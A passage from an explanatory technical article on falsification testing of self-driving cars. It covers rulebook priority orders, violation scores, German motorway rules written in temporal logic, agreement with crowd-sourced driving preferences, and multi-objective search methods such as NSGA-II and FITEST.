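| Run B, violation (m) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

Run A is worse when scored by the largest violation, because it once came within 80 centimetres of a car, while run B is worse when scored by the sum, because it was a little too close throughout. Chang and colleagues use the largest violation by default, which penalises a single very close approach, and test the sum as an alternative.

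When violations are summed over time steps, a car that passes a parked vehicle at twice the speed gets roughly half the score, because it spends half as many steps inside the 2-metre zone. The faster pass is more dangerous. The largest violation is the same at either speed, but it is also the same for a brief lapse and a long one that are equally severe at their worst. An engineer who cares about a car that stays too close to a lorry for a kilometre would want the sum.

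Choosing between the sum and the largest value makes no difference for a falsifier that records only whether a run broke the clearance rule, because both are positive exactly when at least one step has a positive violation. The choice matters for a planner, or for anyone comparing two runs that both broke the rule.

### The same verdict for a different reason

Chang and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by comparing the rulebook's judgements with those in a public dataset, where human annotators had said which of two drives they preferred. They changed the definition of one kind of rule at a time and counted how often the rulebook's preferred drive changed and how often a different rule decided the comparison.

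The variants were the summed clearance score and two changes of geometry. By default, the benchmark sorts nearby vehicles into front, left and right using the ego vehicle's future path. One variant uses the direction the car is pointing instead. The results can differ when the car is about to turn, because a vehicle straight ahead of it may be to one side of its path. The other geometry variant checks only whether the centre of the car is on the correct side of the road, while the default requires the whole car to be there. Under this variant, a car 2 metres wide could reach almost a metre over the line without breaking the rule.

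| Definition | Agreement with people | Changed preferences | Changed deciding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.97% | – | – |
| Clearance, summed | 80.92% | 6 | 1 |
| Clearance, sorted by the car's heading | 81.63% | 23 | 251 |
| Correct side, centre of the car only | 78.95% | 69 | 171 |

Summing the clearance violations changed little. In at least five of the six preferences that changed, the same rule still decided the comparison but favoured the other drive, as in the parked-car example.

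Sorting vehicles by heading raised agreement with people by less than a percentage point, but it changed the deciding rule in 251 comparisons. In at least 228 of those, the preferred drive stayed the same. The choice of definition therefore changes the reason for a preference more often than the preference itself. An engineer using the deciding rule to diagnose a problem might look for a fault in how the car follows traffic when the problem is how it passes.

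The two versions may also disagree when the priorities change. Suppose both favour the same drive, but side clearance decides the comparison under one definition and lane keeping decides it under the other. Moving a third rule above lane keeping but below side clearance could then reverse the second result without changing the first. Agreement under one priority order is therefore weak evidence of how well each individual rule captures what people care about.

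For a falsifier that records which rules a run broke, these changes matter more than one would expect from the agreement figures. Counting a close approach under left clearance instead of front clearance changes the list of broken rules, and so can change which counterexamples the search ranks as most serious.

Checking only the centre of the car lowered agreement by two points. This is some evidence that people mind when a car partly crosses into oncoming traffic, and that the stricter definition is closer to their judgement.

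The wording of a rule also leaves its thresholds open. Chang and colleagues tuned theirs one rule at a time, starting with the most important and keeping the candidate value that best matched the human judgements. Agreement on held-out data rose from 80.9 to 81.8 percent, but the reported spread was about two points, so the gain may be noise.

### Traffic law as formulas

Engineers can choose a clearance threshold themselves, but a traffic rule is law, so its formula ought to agree with what a court would decide. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues formalized nine rules for German motorways, drawing on the German road traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They first restated each rule in precise ordinary language so that lawyers could check it, then translated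 it into metric temporal logic, which combines yes-or-no statements with time limits and can also refer to the past.

Their rule on following distance shows what this involves. In simplified form it is

G(same lane ∧ vehicle ahead ∧ no recent cut-in ⇒ safe distance).

The ego vehicle must always keep a safe distance from a vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle cut in during the last 3 seconds. This exception gives the driver time to restore the gap. ScenicRules' clearance scores, as printed, have no such exception, so the ego vehicle breaks the rule as soon as another car cuts in too closely.

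The law doesn't give the safe distance as a number. Maierhofer and colleagues compute it from the two cars' braking distances plus the distance the following car covers before it reacts:

d = v²/(2a) − v′²/(2a′) + v·t,

where v is the following car's speed, a its strongest braking, t its reaction time, and v′ and a′ are the speed and strongest braking of the car ahead. They set a at 10 metres per second squared, a′ at 10.5 and t at 0.3 seconds. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), the safe distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11 metres. With a reaction time of 1 second it would be 32 metres.

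A German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in metres, gives 54 metres. In their survey of this field, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) describe the 2020 formalization as using such rules, but Maierhofer and colleagues print the braking formula. The two distances differ by a factor of five at this speed, so a run could comfortably pass one check and badly fail the other.

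Other legal terms needed numbers too. Maierhofer and colleagues define abrupt braking as a deceleration of more than 2 metres per second squared, if no vehicle is ahead. A vehicle is in congestion if at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane travel at 10 kilometres per hour or less. German law forbids passing on the right, with some exceptions. One exception lets a driver in congestion or a queue go slightly faster than the traffic to the left, and the formula sets "slightly" at 20 kilometres per hour.

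They then checked the rules on more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from drone recordings of German motorways, with a few seconds of driving for each.

| Rule | Vehicles that kept it |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 62.9% |
| No unnecessary braking | 94.9% |
| Speed limit | 77.9% |
| Not impeding traffic | 99.8% |
| No passing on the right | 99.2% |
| No stopping; no reversing or U-turns; emergency lane | 100% each |
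| All of these together | 36.6% |

The perfect results show only that the formulas raised no false alarms, because nobody in the recordings stopped or turned round, and no traffic jam called for an emergency lane. But 63.4 percent of ordinary drivers broke at least one rule within seconds, even though the reaction time of 0.3 seconds makes the distance rule lenient. The separate failure rates add up to only 65.3 percent, so fewer than 2 percent of vehicles broke more than one rule. If human drivers break the rules this often, a falsifier that uses the same rules will easily find counterexamples, many of them behaviour that police and other drivers tolerate.

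Manas and colleagues describe two ways to bring thresholds closer to practice. One is to allow for how authorities enforce the law, as in a formalization that tolerates speeds 5 percent over the limit. The other is to take the threshold from recorded driving, as one group did when it examined hundreds of lane changes to find how far a car usually drifts sideways before it interferes with others. Either approach can count a common offence as compliance, which a manufacturer might struggle to defend in court.

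Driving rules also have exceptions. Manas and colleagues describe a framework that writes a base rule, such as a ban on crossing a solid line, and then adds layers of exceptions, such as permission to cross it with care to get round a stalled vehicle. In the blocked-lane case, this exception means that a careful pass doesn't break the line rule, whereas a rulebook with priorities alone treats the pass as a violation and a counterexample, although it ranks it as far less serious than a crash.

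An exception written into a rule covers only the cases the rule's writer foresaw. If the lane rule allows a car to cross the line to pass a stalled vehicle, a car that crosses to avoid a fallen tree still violates it. Giving collision avoidance priority over the lane rule covers any obstacle, but a car that strays 1.5 metres over the line gets the same lane-rule score whether or not it needed to cross. A tester can combine the two approaches by writing known exceptions into the rules and leaving unforeseen conflicts to the priorities.

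Manas and colleagues also report that researchers have extended temporal-logic formalizations to urban intersections, including right of way and traffic lights. But most work covers only part of one country's traffic code, and the rules vary by place. For example, turning right on a red light is legal in most American states and illegal in some countries. Language models could speed up the translation of legal text into logic, but they can invent rules or misread exceptions. It is safer for legal experts to write the rules in restricted English, which software then converts into logic in a fixed way.

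*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) turns traffic rules into Prolog, a logic programming language, and *MakSafe* (2026) provides a framework for specifying and checking road safety rules in terms of space and time. Even a formula that correctly captures the law doesn't give the falsifier a severity score, and some laws have no obvious one. The distance rule has a natural score, the number of metres by which the gap falls short. But Maierhofer and colleagues detect a U-turn when the car's direction differs from the lane's by more than about 90 degrees, and it is hard to see why 120 degrees should be a worse violation than 100.

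## Deciding which rule comes first

A violation score measures how badly a run breaks one rule, not how important that rule is relative to others. Engineers have to specify the priority order separately, and there are many possible orders. Two rules allow three partial orders, since either can rank above the other or the two can be incomparable. Three rules allow 19. For the 19 rules of ScenicRules, Chang and colleagues put the number above 10^35, excluding orders in which two rules have equal rank. Ranking all 19 rules in a single chain from highest to lowest would still allow about 10^17 orders.

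Nineteen rules make only 171 pairs to compare, but someone who ranks them pair by pair can end up in a circle, with clearance above lane keeping, lane keeping above the speed limit, and the speed limit above clearance. The list of rules also tends to grow. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in nuTonomy's production software in 2019, and they estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. At that size, there are 19,900 pairs to compare.

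### Ranking groups of rules

Chang and colleagues handle the size of the problem with a hierarchical rulebook, which ranks groups of rules with similar purposes. If one group ranks above another, every rule in it takes precedence over every rule in the other. The rules within each group form a smaller rulebook. For example, they may all have equal rank, or the rules that protect pedestrians and cyclists may come first.

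The 19 rules fall into seven groups, which have this baseline order:

| Place | Rule group | What its rules are for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety-critical | protecting road users from direct harm |
| 2 | Road compliance | keeping the car within the structure of the road |
| 3 | Safety-enhancing | making traffic safer and smoother when there is no immediate danger |
| 4 | Social interpretability | making the car predictable to other people |
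| 5 | Precautionary measures | reducing risks that could arise soon |
| Lowest | Progress | reaching the destination |
| Lowest | Passenger comfort | a smooth ride |

Seven groups of rules can be ranked in a chain in 5,040 ways, few enough for a computer to try them all. A person can also reorder the groups without considering each rule. Chang and colleagues give the example of an ambulance on duty, for which progress may rank above road compliance so that it can drive against traffic. Social interpretability may deserve a higher place at a busy intersection, where hesitation confuses other drivers. A car with weak brakes needs more room, so its precautionary and safety-enhancing rules should move up.

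The drawback is that all the rules in a group change priority together. If the ambulance's road-compliance group also contains the rule about staying in the drivable area, then allowing the ambulance to drive against the traffic also allows it to mount the pavement. The collision rules would still protect people standing there, but an engineer who wanted to allow only driving against the traffic would have to split the group.

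Grouping rules predates the benchmark. Censi and colleagues expected their 200 rules to fit into about a dozen ordered groups, with human safety at the top and comfort and progress at the bottom. In their survey, Manas and colleagues describe a related scheme in which every rule belongs to a class and the classes form a single chain, so any two rules can be compared.

### Asking drivers what they prefer

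Grouping the rules leaves fewer orders to choose from, but that doesn't mean the baseline order is good. Chang and colleagues tested their baseline order on the public dataset they also used to compare rule definitions. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) collected the dataset at the self-driving company Motional and presented it in *The Reasonable Crowd*.

The dataset has 92 traffic scenarios and 576 simulated drives through them. Annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, watched videos of two drives through the same scenario and picked the one with the more reasonable driving. Helou and colleagues accepted only people who reported driving more than 20,000 miles in North America and passed a test on easy pairs. Sixty-five annotators compared 1,682 pairs and made 40,560 judgements, or about 24 per pair.

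The annotators often disagreed. In 180 of the pairs, at most 60 percent of them chose the same drive, while in 763 pairs more than 90 percent did.

Helou and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to get one label per pair. The model gives each drive a strength, and the probability that an annotator picks drive x over drive y is x's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. A drive of strength 3 should therefore be picked over a drive of strength 1 three times in four. The drive with the higher fitted strength counts as the one people prefer, and a rulebook agrees with people on a pair if it ranks that drive higher.

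| Method | Agreement with the labels | Fitted to the dataset? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier rulebook, with a decision tree | 78.4% ± 2.8 | the tree only |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% ± 2.5 | yes |
| Hierarchical rulebook, baseline order | 80.9% ± 1.8 | no |
| Random forest | 82.3% ± 2.4 | yes |
| Median single annotator | 84.1% | – |

Subject-matter experts at Motional wrote the earlier rulebook, ranking 14 rules without seeing the data. It left 118 pairs of drives unranked, mostly because it treats clearance on the left and on the right as incomparable. The annotators did have preferences about some of these pairs. In one, 11 of 14 people preferred a drive that passed too close to vehicles on its right over one that passed too close on its left. Helou and colleagues used a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the scores, to settle the unranked pairs.

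A random forest, which combines many decision trees, agreed with people slightly more often than the hierarchical rulebook did. But an engineer can trace each of the rulebook's rankings to the rule that decided it, while there is no short explanation of why the forest ranks one drive above another. Being able to trace the rankings seems worth losing about a point and a half of agreement, particularly as the margins of error overlap.

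Logistic regression adds up the weighted differences between two drives' scores, which allows the trade-offs that rulebooks forbid. Yet it came within two points of the hierarchical rulebook and did slightly better than the earlier one. The rulebooks don't need training data to set their order, but these results are weak evidence that people's preferences follow strict priorities rather than weights.

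The results also don't show that grouping improved on the experts' ranking, because Chang and colleagues changed the rules as well as their order. They say they designed their rulebook independently of the dataset, but the independence is not complete. One of them, Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, co-wrote the 2021 study, which had pointed to possible improvements in the earlier rulebook.

Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement, about 20 percent of pairs, to differences between people, since the median annotator agrees with the labels only 84.1 percent of the time. This is partly right, because the label is close to random where opinion is almost evenly split. But a method that always picked the option most annotators preferred would score 100 percent. The 84.1 percent figure is better read as the score an ordinary experienced driver would get on the same test.

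The test covers some parts of the ranking much better than others. All the scenarios take place in sunny weather on two simple maps, without traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. The most common violations were of the rules on vehicle clearance and lane keeping. There were few collisions, and the videos didn't always show clearly whether one had occurred. So the agreement figures depend mostly on the rules in the middle of the ranking.

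The data provide no evidence about which rules belong at the bottom of the ranking. Annotators can't easily judge speed or comfort from a video, and Chang and colleagues left out progress and passenger comfort because of the dataset's limitations. They argue that including these rule groups would do no harm because they rank lowest, but they assume that ranking without evidence from the annotators.

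### Fitting the order to the scenario

One order may not suit every situation, so Chang and colleagues also let an algorithm rearrange the groups to match people's choices. The algorithm starts from the baseline order and counts how often that order agrees with those choices. It tries every swap of two groups, keeps the one that raises agreement most, and repeats until no swap helps. A more cautious version swaps only neighbouring groups, which suits an engineer who trusts most of the original order.

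They ran the algorithm separately for each of the 92 scenarios, always keeping the safety-critical group on top. Agreement rose from about 81 percent to 85.1 percent when only neighbouring groups could be swapped, and to 86.0 percent when any two could. An exhaustive search over all the orders also reached 86.0 percent, so the algorithm found the best possible result. With progress and comfort left out, only four groups could move, giving 24 possible orders per scenario. Two rounds of six swaps take about half as much work as trying all 24 orders, so the savings here are small. With six movable groups, there would be 720 orders but only 15 swaps per round.

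The improvement is harder to interpret because the algorithm chooses each order by its agreement with a set of labels, and Chang and colleagues don't describe scoring the result on a separate set. They did split the data to tune the rules' thresholds, using the same five-way split as Helou and colleagues, who kept each scenario entirely on one side. A scenario has about 18 labelled pairs on average. Choosing the best of 24 orders for those pairs can't lower agreement, and will often raise it by chance.

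The gain of five points is also only about 84 of the 1,682 pairs, or less than one per scenario. The pairs aren't independent, either, because each scenario has about six drives, and a new order that moves one drive up the list can change several pairs at once. Chang and colleagues conclude that human preferences depend on context. That is plausible, and the ambulance example illustrates it without any data, but the 86 percent measures how well the orders fit choices already made, not how well they would predict new ones. A fairer test would fit each order on some of a scenario's drives and score it on the others.

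Even then, a car on the road, or a falsifier with a new scenario program, would have no labelled pairs to learn from. It would need some way to recognise what kind of situation it is in and which rule order applies. Chang and colleagues describe learning preferences accurately from data as an open problem.

Even with the best order for each scenario, found by exhaustive search, the rulebook disagrees with people on 14 percent of pairs, or about 236. Reordering the groups below the safety-critical one cannot fix these disagreements. They must come from noisy labels, the rules' definitions and thresholds, the order within groups, or considerations that the rules omit.

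### Who caused the violation

One scenario points to such an omission. Several pedestrians come close to the ego vehicle. The baseline order ranks safety-enhancing rules above social interpretability, so the best drive takes evasive action, such as a lane change, to keep as much clearance as possible. Most annotators preferred the car to hold its course. The algorithm matched this preference by moving social interpretability above the safety-enhancing rules.

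Chang and colleagues suggest that responsibility explains the annotators' choice. The pedestrians walked towards the car, so people didn't blame the car for the lack of clearance. The clearance score measures only distance, so it is the same whoever closed the gap.

If this is right, swapping the groups corrects the ranking in this scenario, but for the wrong reason. If the car itself had steered towards people standing still, a rulebook with predictability above clearance would still rank holding course higher, and few annotators would agree. It would be better to change the clearance rule so that it counts only clearance lost through the ego vehicle's own actions. Maierhofer and colleagues' rule for German motorways already does something similar by making an exception for recent cut-ins.

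Another possible explanation is that the annotators watched finished drives and could see how each one turned out. Holding course past approaching pedestrians looks sensible in a video where nobody steps closer, but moving over may be more reasonable for a driver who doesn't yet know what the pedestrians will do.

In 2019, Censi and colleagues brought responsibility into a rulebook by splitting its collision rule in two, one for collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault and one for collisions that others cause. They ranked the at-fault rule higher. They say that this captures responsibility-sensitive safety, a 2017 model that assigns blame using formal definitions of safe driving.

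In an experiment with nuTonomy's research car, they led the motion planner to believe that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving towards it at 1 metre per second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed almost 13 metres to stop and could not avoid a collision.

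When the only collision rule scored the car's speed at impact, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to brake. With the at-fault rule ranked first, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way, at a higher speed. On a straight path, those figures give an impact speed of about 4.1 metres per second. One more metre of braking would reduce that speed to about 3.4 metres per second and the car's kinetic energy at impact by about a third.

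So the planner chose a harder crash because someone else would be to blame for it. The difference is small at these speeds, but a strict priority doesn't limit how much harder the crash can be. If the only choice is between touching another car at walking pace, with the ego vehicle at fault, and hitting a wrong-way driver at 15 metres per second, the rulebook ranks the second option higher. The ego vehicle's passengers, who are not to blame, also take the harder impact, and the other driver may be ill or confused rather than reckless.

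Placing a rule about harm to people above both collision rules would prevent the worst of this, and Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top of their illustrative ranking. But that rule alone would then decide most serious collisions, and fault would matter only when the expected harm was equal.

Ranking by fault is much less troubling in a falsifier, because it affects only which simulated crashes an engineer sees first. An engineer learns little about the software from a collision that no driver could have avoided, and a separate at-fault rule moves it down the list. The problem returns if the engineer then repairs or trains the planner to do well on that list, because the planner would learn to avoid being at fault even if that led to a worse crash.

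### A fallen rider and a puddle

Chang and colleagues begin their paper with two real drives in which rules conflict. One is the Waymo car that swerved around the fallen scooter rider, which they take from a 2024 report by the Austin television station KXAN. The other, from a 2025 post by Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy, shows a Tesla entering the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Chang and colleagues interpret this as putting passenger comfort ahead of staying on the correct side of the road.

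The Waymo case is easy for almost any rulebook. The baseline order puts collisions first, so swerving ranks above hitting the rider. If there had been a car in the opposite lane, swerving could have replaced one collision with another, and the order of the rules within the safety-critical group would have mattered.

The puddle example is more revealing because the car's behaviour goes against the baseline order. Road compliance ranks second and passenger comfort last, so any crossing onto the wrong side of the road counts as worse than any amount of splashing and jolting. A falsifier using that order would report the Tesla's drive as a failure, although many drivers would do the same on an empty road without worrying about it.

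This example isn't enough reason to rank comfort above keeping to the correct side of the road, since that order would also let a car cross the centre line to avoid a gentle bump. The driver may have avoided the puddle for safety, because it might have hidden a pothole or made the tyres lose their grip, but none of the 19 rules is about standing water. The correct-side rule also gives the same score whether the oncoming lane is empty or full. An engineer could therefore accept the Tesla's drive without changing the priorities, either by adding a rule about hazards on the road surface or by making the correct-side rule depend on oncoming traffic.

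Neither video shows what priorities the software used, if any. A learned driving system may have no explicit ranking, and many different rulebooks would produce the same swerve. The two cases show that real cars encounter these conflicts, but they are poor evidence of how the cars resolve them.

### How much the law settles

If engineers can't work out the right order from the behaviour of drivers or cars, they might look for it in the law. Traffic codes mostly list duties without ranking them. Germany went further in 2021, when it added section 1e to its Road Traffic Act, which requires vehicles with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the vehicle can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must take account of their importance and give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid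 endangering one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

This settles only the top of a rulebook. The section doesn't rank the other interests, so it doesn't help decide whether lane keeping should come before clearance, or progress before comfort.

Even for the highest priorities, the legal ranking doesn't fully match the benchmark's rules, because the law protects life in general and the rules distinguish between kinds of road user. The benchmark scores a collision with a car by the kinetic energy both vehicles lose, whether or not anyone inside is hurt. If an engineer ranks collisions with pedestrians and cyclists strictly above collisions with vehicles, brushing a cyclist's elbow counts as worse than a crash that kills the occupants of another car. A rule that scores the energy transferred to human bodies, as Censi and colleagues proposed, is closer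 to the German law.

When no statute ranks the conflicting rules, courts can also apply the doctrine of necessity, which Manas and colleagues mention. This legal defence excuses a driver who breaks a rule to prevent a greater harm. A court applies it after the event, once the facts are known, so it needs no complete ranking in advance. A driving system has to act during the conflict, so its designers have to anticipate how a court would rule.

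Censi and colleagues think that, after an informed public debate, national or global regulation should set the most important priorities, which concern safety and liability, rather than leaving them to engineers. Manufacturers would set the rest. They put human safety at the top and consider every other priority open to discussion.

A regulator could publish a rulebook with a short partial order, and each manufacturer could add priorities between rules that the regulator left unranked. Added priorities never reverse a comparison, so every manufacturer's version would keep the regulator's rankings. The regulator's order alone would be of limited use for falsification, because it would leave many counterexamples incomparable.

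### Fixed lists and exceptions

The best argument for writing the order down is that people can then dispute it. Someone who thinks a car should never cross a solid line to save a few seconds can find the relevant priority and object to it. With a table of weights, they would have to work out what the weights imply in each case. Manas and colleagues add that a ranking can help justify the car's behavior after an incident, since a log can record that the car broke one rule to keep a higher one. Such records could help a court decide whether breaking the rule was reasonable.

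The objection is that no fixed ranking of rules can anticipate what matters in each situation. Chang and colleagues concede much of this in their examples of the ambulance and the weak brakes, and respond by changing the order to suit the scenario. Manas and colleagues conclude that formal rules alone often cannot handle the ambiguities and exceptions of real driving, and that engineers increasingly need to combine them with learning.

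The alternative is to write exceptions into the rules themselves, like the one that lets a car cross a solid line to pass a stalled vehicle. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) studies rules in which each exception specifies what to do instead. For example, a care robot asked to open the curtains should do so unless the user is undressed. In that case it should refuse and explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them. The phrase "A unless B, in which case C" translates into two ordinary conditionals, "if not B, then A" and "if B, then C". Software can then check a set of such rules for contradictions and work out what the robot must do.

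A similar rule for the pedestrian scenario might require the car to keep its clearance. If the pedestrians are the ones approaching, the car would instead hold its lane and slow down, moving away only if contact is imminent.

A ranking with relief of distress above privacy, and privacy above obedience, gives the robot the same answers about the curtains as the chain of exceptions in all three cases. The chain also adds a duty to explain, which no ordering of the three concerns would produce. However, Troquard and colleagues' logic doesn't give a falsifier a degree of violation, because it determines only whether the robot did what it ought to do.

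Uncertainty is a harder problem for rankings. Wongpiromsarn's example of the car near a pavement showed that the best choice also depends on how small a risk of collision counts as acceptable, so a published ranking without that threshold doesn't determine what the car should do. Rulebooks also don't show how close a comparison was, because they either rank a pair or leave it unranked. By contrast, the learned models of Helou and colleagues tended to be more confident on pairs where the annotators agreed more.

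These objections matter more for a planner than for a falsifier. An engineer who keeps the violation scores from every finished falsification run can quickly re-sort them under a different rule order and see which counterexamples stay near the top. If the same few crashes lead the list under every reasonable order, the choice of order hardly matters for those failures. But re-sorting can't reveal failures in runs the search never tried, and a falsifier that follows a ranking uses it to choose which simulations to run.

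## Searching several objectives without priorities

A falsifier can also choose its simulations without ranking the requirements. The simplest way is to combine them all into one number and use an ordinary search to maximize or minimize it.

### Adding everything up

*PAFOT* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Neelofar and Aleti, 2024) tests a driving system in CARLA by steering two other cars around the ego vehicle. It searches with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates from each round, recombines them and makes small random changes. The algorithm tries to minimise a linear combination of the estimated time to collision, the smallest distance to another car, a safety distance that depends on the cars' relative speed and acceleration, and the time the run takes to produce a violation. The first and last of these are in seconds, and the other two are in metres.

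Suppose all four objectives have equal weight, and the safety distance is 6 metres in both of two invented runs. In the first, the cars come within half a metre and half a second of a collision, and the run takes 30 seconds. In the second, they never come closer than 5 metres and 3 seconds, and the run takes 10 seconds. The totals are 37 and 24. The search favours the lower total, so it ranks the harmless run higher. Execution time varies by tens of seconds, which outweighs the differences in distance and time to collision.

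Changing only the unit of one score can reverse which run a plain sum ranks as worse. With the ScenicRules scores, the collision with a pedestrian at 10 metres per second scored 10.7 in kilojoules and the car 20 metres beyond the kerb scored 409, so the sum treats leaving the road as far worse. In joules, the collision scores about 10,700 and the order reverses.

Engineers can rescale the scores before adding them. *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) applies the function x/(x + 1) to each distance x, which turns 1 into 0.5, 9 into 0.9 and 99 into 0.99. No quantity can then outweigh the others just because its numbers are larger. However, the function still treats a gap of 1 metre like a gap of 1 kilometre per hour, and any weights set a rate of exchange between requirements that someone has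 to justify, as they would a priority.

The choice of weights can matter a lot. *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* (2022) combines a score generated from the requirement by software with one written by an engineer, using a parameter p to set the balance. In 34 of 39 test problems, p affected how often the search found a failure. The share of successful searches differed by 2 to 62 percentage points between the best and worst values of p, with an average difference of 23.6. No single value of p did as well as choosing the best value for each problem.

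Some failures never have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. For example, suppose three runs score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 on two rules. If the weights add up to 1, the run that breaks both rules always totals 4, while at least one of the others totals 5 or more. A search that maximises the sum will therefore move away from the run that breaks both rules.

### One generation of NSGA-II

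Pareto search compares runs by Pareto dominance, as a rulebook without priorities does, instead of adding their scores together. The runs that no other run dominates form the Pareto front. The usual algorithm in driving tests is NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm from 2002.

The ego vehicle again meets a stalled car in its lane, and it should keep 2 metres away and stay in the lane. The search varies the ego vehicle's speed and the distance at which it can see the stalled car through fog. The distance score is 2 metres minus the smallest gap between the cars. The lane score is how far the ego vehicle strays over the line, or a negative number if it stays inside. The search has generated four new runs from four earlier ones, and these eight runs, all invented for this example, compete for four places.

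| Run | Speed (m/s) | Sight (m) | Distance score | Lane score | Front | Crowding distance | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 15 | 2.0 | −0.3 | 1 | infinite | yes |
| B | 14 | 20 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.72 | yes |
| C | 13 | 22 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.58 | no |
| D | 11 | 24 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.28 | yes |
| E | 9 | 40 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 1 | infinite | yes |
| F | 6 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2 | – | no |
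| G | 12 | 30 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 3 | – | no |
| H | 7 | 50 | −1.0 | −0.4 | 4 | – | no |

NSGA-II begins with non-dominated sorting. From A to E, the distance score falls while the lane score rises, so none of these five runs dominates another, and they form the first front. C is worse than F on both rules, so it dominates F. The algorithm sets the first front aside and sorts the rest in the same way, which puts F in the second front, G in the third and H in the fourth.

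The algorithm then fills the four places front by front. The first front has five runs, so the algorithm drops the one in the most crowded part of the front. For each score, it takes the difference between a run's two neighbours and divides it by the range of that score across the front, then adds the results to get the run's crowding distance. The runs at the ends of the front get an infinite crowding distance, so the algorithm keeps them. C's neighbours are B and D, which differ by 0.7 on both scores. The ranges are 2.5 and 2.3, so C's crowding distance is 0.28 + 0.30, or 0.58. This is the lowest of the five, so the algorithm drops C.

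To choose each parent, the algorithm draws two survivors at random and takes the one from the better front, or the one with the greater crowding distance if both come from the same front. Between B and D, it would choose D. Crossover and mutation then produce new inputs. In its simplest form, crossover might combine A's speed of 15 metres per second with D's sight distance of 24 metres, and mutation might change the speed to 14.5. The simulator scores four new runs, and the next generation begins.

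This removes the problem of scale. Measuring the lane score in centimetres would not change the fronts, because dominance compares lane scores only with other lane scores. It would not change the crowding distances either, because the algorithm divides by each score's range.

A priority order would select different runs. If distance ranks above lane keeping, the worst run is A, which hits the stalled car, followed by B, C and F. If lane keeping ranks higher, the worst is E, followed by D, C and F. C and F are among the four worst runs under either order, yet NSGA-II drops both. In F the car drives slowly in thick fog, while in A to D it drives fast with a better view. F stays in the log as a counterexample, but it has no offspring, so the search will probably not explore failures in thick fog any further.

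Meanwhile, E is guaranteed a place. It is the sensible drive, in which the car crosses the line to pass with 2.5 metres to spare. An unranked search treats E as the most extreme lane violation and keeps looking for more like it. This is less useful to an engineer who wants to find crashes, but it can be useful for other purposes. *Smart Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Arcaini, Ishikawa and Zhang, 2022) describes a generator that deliberately searches for situations in which the system violates a non-critical requirement to satisfy a critical one.

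A run can be on the front without being the worst run on either rule, as B, C and D are in the table. A Pareto search adds compromises like these to what two separate searches, one per rule, would find. *LeGEND* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the front as a set of solutions that are each optimal on at least one objective, which is too narrow because it excludes these runs.

### Why the sorting fails with many rules

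Dominance becomes rare as the number of rules grows. If the scores were random and independent, a given run would be worse than another on all m rules with probability 1/2^m, so one of the two would dominate the other with probability 2/2^m. This probability is 1/2 for two rules, about 6 percent for five, 0.2 percent for ten, and 1 in 262,144 for the 19 rules of ScenicRules.

In a population of 40 runs with ten such rules, each of the other 39 runs dominates a given run with probability 1/1,024. On average, at least 96 percent of the population is on the first front, so sorting hardly selects anything. Real scores are correlated, since a crash raises several of them at once, so in practice sorting loses its selectivity more slowly as rules are added.

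Selection then depends mostly on crowding distance, which favors unusual scores over serious failures. NSGA-II gives an infinite crowding distance to the runs with the highest and lowest value of each score. With two rules, these are only two runs, because the run with the lowest distance score on the front also has the highest lane score. With 19 rules, they can be 38 different runs, nearly all of a population of 40. Half of them would be selected because they followed some rule better than any other run.

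Researchers call problems with larger numbers of objectives "many-objective", though there is no fixed boundary. *AIM* (Bayati Chaleshtari, Marquer et al., 2024), which presents a method for testing the security of websites, puts the boundary at three or four objectives.

### One failing test for each requirement

Annibale Panichella, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on feature interactions, and other colleagues had argued earlier that testers need at least one test that reaches each objective, not a well-spread set of trade-offs. Their algorithm, MOSA, ranks a test that fully achieves one objective above a test that comes close on several. It archives successful tests and concentrates on the remaining objectives. In the example above, run B already breaks both rules, so MOSA would have no objectives left to search for.

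Ben Abdessalem and colleagues adapted MOSA to driving and named the result FITEST. They tested two versions of a partly self-driving system from the company IEE, each with four features: cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. The features can send conflicting commands, for example when cruise control tells the car to accelerate and pedestrian protection tells it to brake. An integration component selects which command the car follows, and FITEST searches for cases where that choice is wrong.

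FITEST has one objective for every pair of a branch in the integration component's code and a safety requirement, such as stopping at a stop sign. Each objective is a number from 0 to 3:

| Value | What the run has achieved |
|---|---|
| above 2 | it has not reached the branch |
| above 1, up to 2 | it has reached the branch, but the component has not unsafely overridden the responsible feature |
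| above 0, up to 1 | the component has unsafely overridden the feature, but the car has kept the requirement |
| 0 | the car has broken the requirement |

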